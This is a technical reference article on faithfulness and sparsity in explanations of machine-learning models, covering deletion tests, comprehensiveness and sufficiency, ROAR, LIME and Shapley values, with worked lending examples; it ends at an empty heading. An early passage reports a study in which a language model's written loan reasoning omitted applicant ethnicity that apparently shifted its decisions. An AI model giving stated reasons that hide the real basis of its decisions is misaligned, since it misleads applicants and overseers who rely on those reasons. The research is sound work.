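# Faithfulness and sparsity in explanations of machine-learning models

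## What faithful and sparse mean for an explanation

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as "approve" or "reject". Most modern models do this with far more arithmetic than anyone can follow, so researchers have devised ways to produce explanations, which are shorter accounts of why a model gave the output it did. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the output depends on, and sparse if it names few things. People usually want short explanations, but a short account of a long computation has to leave something out.

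In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) put seven language models in the role of loan officer. One invented applicant, Andre Thompson, was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567 who wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described Thompson as Caucasian, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it. In its written reasoning, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud. When the application described Thompson as African American and gave the same finances, the model called the income strong in its reasoning and approved the loan.

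Either set of reasons would seem acceptable on its own. A single flipped decision could be due to chance, since the researchers collected only one response to each version. But across 1,490 such pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the reasoning cited ethnicity as a ground in only 1.7% of cases. Another language model wrote the paired versions and may sometimes have changed more than the ethnicity, though a quality filter removed many of the worse ones. Most likely, some decisions depended on a fact that the stated reasons omitted.

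A US regulation requires lenders to send rejected applicants a brief notice with the "principal reasons" for the decision. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read both the regulation and its purpose as requiring those reasons to be faithful, meaning that they reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

### Models and their explanations

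*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the basic terms mathematically. A model is a function f that gives a prediction f(x) for an input x with K features, such as the entries on a form or the words of a text. An explanation E(f, x) is the information about the model that the user receives. It is often a feature attribution, which gives each of the K features a score. It can also be a rationale, which picks out some features without scoring them, or a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one.

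Explanations also differ in where they come from. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines a post-hoc explanation as one produced after training, for a model whose developers did not consider how to explain it. A common post-hoc method scores each input feature by how much the output would change if that feature changed slightly. The paper defines an inherently interpretable model as one whose architecture provides the explanation. The classic example is a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, so the path an input takes through the tree is the explanation. Subhash and colleagues write E(f) = f for a model f that is its own explanation.

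A language model's written reasoning is hard to classify as post-hoc or built in, though the label matters less than whether the reasoning gives the model's real reasons for its answer. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists it among post-hoc techniques. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language processing, sorts explanations by when they appear. By that criterion, reasoning that arrives together with the answer would count as built in.

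### Faithfulness and plausibility

A loan officer might well accept the reasons given for the janitor's rejection, which makes them plausible. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's own reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the field kept confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it could lead the judge to rely on the prediction for reasons that had nothing to do with it, whereas an obviously absurd one would at least put the judge on guard.

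Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of every weight in the model (the numbers it learned in training) is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. An explanation that repeats back the features its audience said they would have used is perfectly plausible to them but has no connection with the model. When an explanation seems implausible, such as one that lists "the" and "a" as the words a film-review classifier relies on, it may be wrong, or the classifier may really have picked up a quirk of its training data.

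Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. They also reject comparing explanations with human-written correct answers, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. They argue that better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either, and give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

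People can still help test faithfulness if they are asked to predict the model's behavior instead of judging the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) says that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition is testable, but human predictions may be an insensitive measure. In an online experiment with artificial feature attributions, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that more correct explanations did not necessarily make people better at predicting the model. Such a result may be due to the readers as much as to the explanation.

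### Three assumptions behind the tests

Tests of faithfulness are indirect because no one can check an explanation against a model's true reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use, but left open whether those assumptions hold.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models that always agree is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample. One program may sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by splitting the list and merging the halves. Their outputs are always identical, but accurate explanations of them should differ. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) holds that this is normal in machine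 learning, where many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The assumption also supports a more modest check, on whether a surrogate makes the same decisions as the model. A surrogate that fails this check is certainly wrong somewhere, but one that passes may still use different reasoning.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A faithful explanation can look suspect under this assumption because it changes when the input barely changes and the decision stays the same. For example, suppose a decision tree rejects applicants with incomes under $40,000 outright and checks the debts of everyone else. If two heavily indebted applicants earn $39,900 and $40,100, the tree rejects the first for income and the second for debt, so the explanations should differ even though the applicants are nearly alike.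 Jacovi and Goldberg add that the assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for establishing it, since a proof could require checking the entire input space.

Explanations that give each feature a score rest on the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Under this assumption, a tester can delete the supposedly important parts and expect the output to change. But independence can easily fail. For example, suppose a model rejects anyone who has a recent bankruptcy or no income. If an applicant has both problems, removing either one alone leaves the rejection in place, so a test that deletes one feature at a time would find that neither matters.

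### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Researchers mostly used these three assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case where it violated one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because every method would fail such a test. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted a graded measure that would let a researcher call a method faithful enough for some use. A method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering, or be trustworthy only for one group of similar inputs.

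Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of them, sufficiency, is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the tester keeps only the inputs that the explanation names (lower is better). Another, comprehensiveness, is the fall when the tester removes those inputs (higher is better). Suppose a model rejects an applicant who has a bankruptcy and a second problem, either of which is enough for rejection. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy gets a perfect score on sufficiency, since the bankruptcy alone brings rejection, but scores zero on comprehensiveness, since the model would still reject the applicant without it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model" leaves choices open, and that the purpose of the explanation has to settle them. An applicant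 who plans to reapply needs to know about both problems, because either one would lead to another rejection.

Models that supposedly explain themselves also need to be tested for faithfulness. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had argued that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models because their explanations are more faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg answered that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise" and should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They had in mind attention, a mechanism by which a network assigns weights to the positions in a text and adds up their contents. Because the weights are easy to read, many researchers for a while took them to show which words mattered. Madsen and colleagues explain that in the classic design, a recurrent network mixes information between positions before attention is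 applied, so a large weight on the fifth position is not a large weight on the fifth word.

The warning matters most when only part of a model is readable. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve the term "interpretable model" for systems with explicit decision logic on a human scale. A small decision tree meets that standard because anyone can check it by working through a case by hand, but a large network with one readable layer does not.

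### What is sparse, and for whom

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, notes that the complete input is a faithful explanation of any decision, because it fully determines the model's behaviour. Such an explanation is useless, so *BAGEL* scores explanations on size as well as faithfulness.

"Sparse" means having few non-zero parts, so a claim of sparsity needs to specify which parts are counted. Imagine a spam filter with a non-zero weight for each of 20,000 words. Its weights are not sparse. An email with 150 different words has non-zero values for 150 of the 20,000 features, so its active features are fairly sparse. An explanation that names three of those words is sparser still. Researchers often call the number of non-zero entries in any such list L0.

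*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many models that are not sparse overall make decisions that a few features can describe faithfully. In one example, a person with no credit history asks for a large loan. That one fact outweighs everything in the applicant's favour, so it is enough to explain the denial, however many features the model uses for other people.

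Sparsity can also be measured without counting features. *BAGEL* treats the importance scores as a probability distribution and computes its entropy, which is low when a few features hold most of the weight. Scafarto, Ciortan and colleagues (2023) use the average importance weight in *Augment to Interpret*, but warn that a low average can mislead, because a method can achieve one by making every weight slightly smaller without singling anything out.

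The usual argument for short explanations is that human attention is limited, and experiments support it in part. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) varied the length and form of explanations and found that longer ones made people slower and less satisfied, with little effect on how often they answered correctly. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments in which added length increased response time on the order of 10 seconds and newly introduced concepts increased it by about 20. The number of lines had a statistically significant effect on response time in only one of the two subject areas. These results suggest that length affects speed and satisfaction more than accuracy, and that a short explanation full of unfamiliar concepts may be harder to follow than a longer one in plain terms.

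Not everyone wants a short explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list in which every item would change the outcome, with a scientist studying protein interactions, who would rather read a long list and discard the false leads than miss a true one. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore treat the value of sparsity as a hypothesis to test for each task.

### Two gaps with one name

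The literature uses "faithfulness gap" for two quantities, one that should be small and one that should be large. The first, here called the approximation gap, is the difference between what an explanation or surrogate (stand-in) model implies and what the model does. It also has other names. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) averages the squared difference between a surrogate's probabilities and the model's and calls the result a fidelity loss, which depends on the inputs included in the average. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) compares the gradients of the model and surrogate (how steeply each output responds to each input) and calls the difference an explanation gap.

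The other quantity comes from two deletion tests. Scafarto and colleagues work with graphs, networks of nodes and edges such as molecules, and their method gives every edge an importance weight. They delete edges from most to least important and record how far the model's internal representation of the graph moves, then repeat the test in the reverse order. If the weights are right, the representation should move early in the first run and late in the second. They call the difference between the two results the faithfulness gap, though deletion gap is a safer name. A larger gap is read as better, and on one synthetic dataset their method scored 0.60, well above its rivals. If 0.60 were instead the average difference between a surrogate's probabilities and the model's, the surrogate would be worthless.

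### Two kinds of cost

Making an explanation sparser may make it less faithful to its model. Subhash and colleagues see frequent tension between the two goals, while Sun and colleagues offer cases where a very short explanation loses no faithfulness. This trade-off is separate from the one between interpretability and accuracy, which is how often a model's predictions are correct. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so shortening it can reduce its faithfulness but not the model's accuracy. Designers of an inherently interpretable model constrain the model itself, which may make it less accurate. Researchers disagree about whether such constraints reduce accuracy. Scafarto and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg as having documented the loss, though that paper does not measure it. Lyu and colleagues found studies in which explanations came with lower accuracy and others in which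 they raised it.

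## How faithfulness is measured by deleting inputs

If an explanation identifies the inputs that a model's output depends on, deleting those inputs should change the output. Most automatic tests of faithfulness start from this idea. They only require running the model again on an altered input, without human judges or an answer key. However, the results depend heavily on how much the tester deletes and what replaces it.

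### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual formulas for text come from a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. It consists of seven language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Comparing a model's explanation with those passages measures plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency to measure faithfulness. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class when it sees the whole input x, and r for the words that the explanation picks out. Then:

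comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

All three probabilities are for the class that the model predicted from the full input, even if the deletion changes its prediction. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

For example, a lender's model might start with a rejection probability of 0.10 and add a fixed amount for each problem in an application: 0.40 for a recent bankruptcy, 0.30 for a low income, 0.10 for high debts and 0.05 for a short job history. An applicant with all four problems would have a rejection probability of 0.95. If an explanation names the bankruptcy and the income, deleting both lowers the probability to 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. Keeping only those two gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.15.

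Both numbers need a point of comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also calculated them for words ranked at random. With their film-review classifier, which was accurate, the random ranking had a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, had 0.093. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the classifier was poor and even the random ranking had a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.005, probably because the classifier's probabilities changed little whichever words it received. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the selected words than with the full text. LIME's average on one reading-comprehension dataset was −0.079.

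Researchers who explain graph networks use the same two differences under other names. If G is the graph and S is the part that the explanation selects, then:

Fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without S)

Fidelity− = p(G) − p(S alone)

A good explanation has high Fidelity+ and low Fidelity−. Usage varies. *BAGEL* keeps the ERASER names for graphs. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) call the first difference simply "fidelity" and also describe an "inverse fidelity", which is the model's accuracy on the selected part minus its accuracy on the whole graph, so a higher value is better.

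### Why explanations must be the same size

Both scores tend to improve as an explanation gets longer. In the lending example, an explanation that names only the bankruptcy has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.45. One that names only the other three problems has scores of 0.45 and 0.40. The second does better on both scores even though it omits the most important reason. An explanation that lists all four problems has the best possible scores.

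Testers therefore compare methods at equal sparsity. For graphs, Li and colleagues define the sparsity of an explanation as 1 − m/M, where m is the number of edges selected and M is the number in the whole graph, so an explanation with 10 of 100 edges has a sparsity of 0.9. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) plots Fidelity+ and Fidelity− against sparsity for its own method and ten others on nine datasets. Gui and colleagues trained one variant to find parts whose removal changes the prediction, and another to find parts that preserve the prediction on their own. Each variant generally did best on the test it was trained for. The main exception was a dataset of sentences classified by sentiment, where a rival method had better Fidelity−. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two words are enough to produce the prediction there, while a tester has to remove many words to change it. If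 so, the best explanation for Fidelity− is much shorter than the best one for Fidelity+.

Such conflicts are a reason to report more than one score. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, Sun (2026) argues that no single metric is enough for all tasks and applications.

DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to choose the fixed size. One is to keep as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. The same percentage can mean very different amounts of text. Documents in the benchmark's collection of medical trial reports average 4,761 words or word pieces, so the top 1% is about 48 of them. In its shortest dataset the average is 16, and 1% is less than a single word. Li and colleagues note a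 similar problem with graphs, where deleting half the edges around a well-connected node may leave the prediction unchanged, while deleting half around a node with few neighbours may overturn it. They consider it unfair to compare fidelity across inputs by matching sparsity alone.

### From single deletions to a deletion gap

A tester can avoid choosing how many inputs to delete by deleting them one at a time until none are left and plotting the model's output as a curve. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) blacked out the pixels in a photograph of an albatross, from most to least important, and recorded the classifier's confidence after each step. The area under the curve was 0.27, which they interpret as meaning that about 27% of the pixels had to be deleted before the classifier completely stopped recognizing the bird.

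The deletion gap uses two such curves, one for each order of deletion. In the lending example, the rejection probability falls by 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 in total. Dividing the fall at each step by 0.85 gives the normalised curves, which run from 0 to 1.

| Inputs deleted | Output, most important first | Share of total fall | Output, least important first | Share of total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
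| 1 | 0.55 | 0.471 | 0.90 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.824 | 0.80 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.941 | 0.50 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines divides the area under each curve into four trapezoids, each a quarter of a unit wide. Their total area is 0.684 when the most important inputs are deleted first and 0.316 when the least important are deleted first. The deletion gap is the difference, 0.368.

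Scafarto and colleagues measure the gap using a network's internal representation of a graph, while Hama and colleagues use the output itself. Hama and colleagues also leave the areas in the units of the output, such as dollars for a model of house prices. Dividing by the total change would be a problem in price prediction because the starting point and end point can have nearly or exactly the same value, which makes the normalised score extremely large or undefined.

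### What the deletion gap rewards

The explanation in the lending example was exactly right, yet its gap of 0.368 is well short of 1. Suppose a second model has the same baseline of 0.10, but its four contributions are 0.80, 0.05, 0 and 0. A correct explanation of this model has a gap of 0.72. For a third model with four equal contributions, both orders of deletion give the same curve, so the gap is 0. The attributions are equally accurate in all three cases, and the gaps differ because some of the models depend on their inputs more unevenly than others.

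The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. The derivation is this reference's own, though it is close to a formula that Hama and colleagues give for additive models. Let the model have n inputs with contributions c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ cₙ ≥ 0, which add up to S, and suppose that the explanation ranks them correctly. When the tester deletes the most important input first, c₁ counts towards the curve from the first step onward, c₂ from the second, and so on. Adding up the trapezoids gives:

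area, most important first = [(n − ½)c₁ + (n − 1½)c₂ + … + ½cₙ] / nS

In the opposite order, the same weights apply in reverse:

area, least important first = [½c₁ + 1½c₂ + … + (n − ½)cₙ] / nS

Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

deletion gap = [(n − 1)c₁ + (n − 3)c₂ + … − (n − 1)cₙ] / nS

This is the formula for the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large population earns everything. In the lending example, the numerator is 3 × 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.25 and the denominator is 4 × 0.85 = 3.40, which gives 0.368 again. The results match because both measures are based on the same kind of curve. Economists line people up from poorest to richest and plot their cumulative share of income, and deleting inputs from least to most important produces a curve of the same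 kind.

So the deletion gap measures concentration as well as truthfulness. For a model of this kind, the correct ranking has the largest possible gap, but the size of that gap depends on the model. If an explanation of the second model wrongly ranked an irrelevant input above the one that contributes 0.05, its gap would still be 0.69, nearly twice that of the perfect explanation of the first model. A tester can therefore use the gap to compare explanations of the same model on the same inputs, but a higher gap on another model or dataset may only mean that fewer inputs matter there.

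The derivation assumes that contributions add up, that none is negative, that their total is above zero, and that the tester deletes one input at a time. It also assumes that the explanation ranks the contributions correctly, but not that it gets their sizes right. An explanation that assigned 0.80 to the bankruptcy and tiny amounts to the other three problems would also have a gap of 0.368, provided that it ranked all four correctly. Hama and colleagues note the existing criticism that deletion tests compare only rankings.

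The gap can exceed 1 when some inputs have negative contributions. For example, a model with a baseline of 0.30 and two inputs, one that adds 0.50 and one that subtracts 0.20, has an output of 0.60. Deleting the positive input first lowers the output to 0.10, which is below the 0.30 left after both are deleted, and the gap is 1.17.

When inputs interact, the correct ranking may be unclear. The Shapley value, a well-known way to assign credit, averages an input's effect over every order in which inputs could be changed. Hama and colleagues show that ranking by Shapley value doesn't always give the best curve. In one version of their example, changing input A alone moves the output by 3, B by 2 and C by 1, but A and B overlap, so changing both moves it by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which puts B ahead of C. But after A, changing C brings the total movement to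 4, while changing B brings it only to 3.5, so the curve rises faster if C comes second. Hama and colleagues don't consider either ranking an error, because the two measures are defined differently. The conflict doesn't arise for models such as logistic regression, where the output always rises with a simple sum of contributions.

Their analysis also supports a check against random ordering, for which the expected area between the two curves is zero, whether or not the inputs interact. A clearly positive gap averaged over many inputs is therefore evidence that a ranking is better than chance. A gap near zero could come from a poor explanation or from a model that relies on all inputs equally.

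### When deletion makes the input unfamiliar

A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the model's output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on pictures altered in this way, and these reached 63.53% accuracy. Most of the information needed was still in the pictures, so the original drop was largely due to unfamiliarity.

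The result also depends on what the tester puts in place of the deleted inputs. Hama and colleagues describe how an oval patch of real pixels on a plain grey background might lead a classifier to label the image a balloon. Blurring the deleted pixels avoids the hard edge, but if the network can still classify blurred pictures, the test will understate how much it depends on those pixels. Zero is a natural replacement for a pixel but a very bad one for a patient's blood sugar. Two replacements can also give different results that are both correct, because they test different things. Comparing a picture with a blurred version may show that its classification depends on many pixels, while comparing it with a version altered to fool the classifier may show that changing a few pixels is enough to change the classification.

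One partial remedy is to replace deleted values with real ones. In their test on house prices in Bangalore, Hama and colleagues gradually changed the features of one real house into those of another. Both ends of the curve were realistic, but the hybrids in between may not have been. *BAGEL* applies a similar idea to the features of graph nodes. It replaces every feature outside the explanation with a random draw from the values in the dataset, and the score is the share of draws in which the prediction stays the same. Each value is realistic on its own, but the combination may not be. For example, a randomly filled loan application could pair a pensioner's age with a student's job history.

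### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). They used each explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture by estimated importance, and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They trained five new networks from scratch for each setting and measured their accuracy on the altered test set. Because these networks were trained on altered pictures, a drop in accuracy should mean that the replaced pixels carried information.

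The procedure was first checked on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. Features were deleted in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would have under a good ranking. With retraining, it held steady until 75% of the features had been deleted and only the informative ones were left.

On real pictures, three popular methods, including one that scores each pixel by its gradient, were no better than random at choosing which pixels to delete, and usually worse. All three had seemed to work when tested without retraining the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did far better than random. Results on CIFAR-10, a smaller picture collection, were partly similar. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*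 (2021), accuracy after retraining didn't fall for three of the methods until 70% of the pixels were gone.

Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the network being tested is no longer the one the explanation describes. The new network can learn to use inputs that the original ignored, so accuracy may stay high even when the explanation correctly identified what the original relied on. Redundancy adds to this problem, because deleting an important input has no effect while a duplicate remains. The score may also depend on the shape of the deleted region. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the best methods produced smooth maps of importance, and smoothing another method's map raised that method's score to a similar level. One possible reason is that a network can estimate a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but can't fill in a whole missing patch.

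Retraining can also leak the correct answer, a problem that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) raise in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. If the pattern of blanks depends on the class the explanation is for, a new network could learn to recognise the pattern instead of the picture. This might help explain how a method can do worse than random deletion.

### Training the model on masked inputs

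Madsen and colleagues instead train the model to handle missing inputs. They used RoBERTa, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words. This kind of training usually hides only about 12% to 15% of words, while a deletion test hides up to 100%. Adapting the model to a task can also erase what it learned about hidden words. During this adaptation, they therefore left half of the examples in each batch intact. In the other half, they hid a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all. The same model can then be used for both its normal task and the deletion test without retraining.

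Across 16 datasets, this masked training didn't lower the model's performance on complete texts, though it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, training sometimes failed to converge. When every word was hidden, models with masked training did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while models with ordinary training did worse. Madsen and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on the masked test texts with those on randomly masked texts, which should be familiar to the model. With masked training, they found almost no sign of unfamiliar inputs, though such a test can't prove that there is no difference.

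One way to score an explanation is to hide the words it ranks as most important, for example the top 10%, recalculate the importance of the remaining words, and repeat until none are left. Recalculating helps with redundancy, because a duplicate becomes important once the first copy is gone. An explanation counts as faithful if the model performs worse than it does when words are hidden at random, and the score is the area between the two performance curves. On short film-review sentences, the gradient method scored 12.2 percentage points. Hiding each word in turn and recording whether the output rose or fell scored 51.6, and a search for the most damaging order of words scored 56.4. One variant of the gradient method scored −3.7, which is worse than random masking.

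The best methods here explain the model by masking words, as the test does, so Madsen and colleagues expected them to do well. The search also optimises the test score directly, so its high score is not independent evidence of faithfulness. The test doesn't work on a model trained without masking, so there was no valid way to check whether masked training made the explanations more faithful. The method can assess a model already in use only if its owner is willing to retrain it. Madsen and colleagues developed it for models that fill in blanks and left text-generating models to later work.

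### Normalised scores

Deletion can lower some models' performance more than others', so Madsen and colleagues also report a relative score. They divide the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve by the area for an ideal explanation, which would lower performance to its fully masked level at the first step. A perfect score should then be 100%, but on the film-review sentences, the search for the most damaging order scored 187.3%. The search can hide the words that support the right answer and leave those that support the wrong one, so the model does worse than it would with no words at all. Madsen and colleagues therefore report the plain area as well.

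Comparing with random deletion doesn't remove the effect of concentration either. In an additive model, the average curve for random deletion is a straight line, and the area between it and the curve for a correct ranking is half the Gini coefficient. A better comparison would be with the best ranking anyone can find for the same model and inputs. By that standard, the gradient method's 12.2 points on the film-review sentences are about 22% of the 56.4 that the search achieved. The search can miss the best ranking, though, and on some datasets hiding each word in turn did better.

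### Testing on real inputs

A tester can also check some explanations without altering any inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use the example of a classifier that labels a landscape photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. If that explanation is faithful, other photographs with zebras should get the same label. They call the probability of a matching label "sufficiency" as well, but here a higher value is better, and the tester looks up real photographs instead of cutting zebras out of them.

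This test works for explanations that state a condition anyone can check. A list of importance scores usually doesn't indicate which other inputs it applies to. Each explanation must also cover several inputs, because one that fits only a single photograph leaves nothing to compare. The result also depends on which inputs are common. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a simple explanation of an animal classifier might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

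## Short explanations fitted to an opaque model

Many post-hoc methods explain a model by fitting a surrogate to it, usually a formula or a set of rules short enough to read. The surrogate also makes predictions, so anyone can measure the approximation gap by comparing them with the model's. The gap comes partly from keeping the surrogate short and partly from the form it takes, such as a simple sum of terms.

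### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time and only needs to be able to run the model. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its verdict on a post, LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the post, each with a random selection of words removed.
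2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear surrogate to the weighted results. The surrogate adds up one coefficient for each word present, and at most K of the coefficients can differ from zero.

The words with non-zero coefficients are the explanation. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

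L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the classifier, x is the original post, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a list with a one for each word present and a zero for each word missing. L is the fidelity loss, a weighted sum of squared differences between the outputs of the classifier and the surrogate. For text, the complexity penalty Ω is zero for surrogates with K words or fewer and infinite for longer ones, so K is a hard limit. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. A larger width σ gives distant copies more weight.

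Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of those words. LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies.

The newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate on posts it hadn't seen, but LIME's explanation featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had picked up a quirk of the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the posts and 99% of those were in the Atheism class.

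Ribeiro and colleagues also described cases where LIME can't work. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the sepia tone is in all of them. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

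*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that LIME's scores also depend on how it weights the copies. Two people can therefore get different explanations of the same prediction even though both fitted their surrogates correctly. One weighting scheme, with no complexity penalty, yields the Shapley values described earlier. This version is called KernelSHAP and belongs to SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

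### What brevity costs and what linearity costs

A small invented model makes it possible to separate the two sources of error. Let a, b and c be independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the model be

f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab

The last term is an interaction, which means that the effect of a depends on b and vice versa. The four terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients, 9 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 18. The best linear surrogates keep the largest single-input terms:

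| Terms allowed | Best linear surrogate | Variance left unexplained | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3a | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 3a + 2b | 5 | 28% |
| 3 | 3a + 2b + c | 4 | 22% |

The 22% loss in the last row is due to linearity. It remains even when the surrogate uses every input, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce an interaction. Any loss beyond that is due to sparsity, and is about 6 percentage points with two terms and 28 with one.

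A surrogate with a more flexible form can remove the loss due to linearity. Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, use a decision tree with a separate linear formula at the end of each branch. Such a tree, if it splits on a, reproduces the invented model exactly: f is 3 + 4b + c when a is +1, and c − 3 when a is −1. The explanation is longer, however, because it needs a condition and a formula for each branch. In a test on loan data with 75 features, Lahiri and Edakunni found that the most important features for an applicant changed when one measure of credit use rose above 81.4, which a single linear formula would have hidden.

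LIME addresses this by fitting the surrogate only near the input being explained. Suppose the input is a = b = c = +1 and each altered copy flips each value with 10% probability. The best three-term surrogate, with a constant added, now leaves only 4% of the variance unexplained, and its coefficients are 4.6, 3.6 and 1. But the best one-term surrogate still leaves 42%. Fitting locally removes most of the loss due to linearity but has much less effect on the loss due to sparsity. The coefficients also apply only in that neighbourhood. Around an input with a = −1, the coefficient of b falls from 3.6 to 0.4.

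Shapley values have a similar limit, although they add up exactly to the model's output for every input. At a = b = c = +1, for example, they credit a with 4, b with 3 and c with 1, and the output is 8. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a way to test such scores on new data. For each feature, the tester averages the scores it received at each of its values to get a curve, then adds up the curves to predict the output. In the invented model, the averaging cancels the interaction, so the curves add up to 3a + 2b + c and again leave 22% unexplained.

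### Most functions have no short rule

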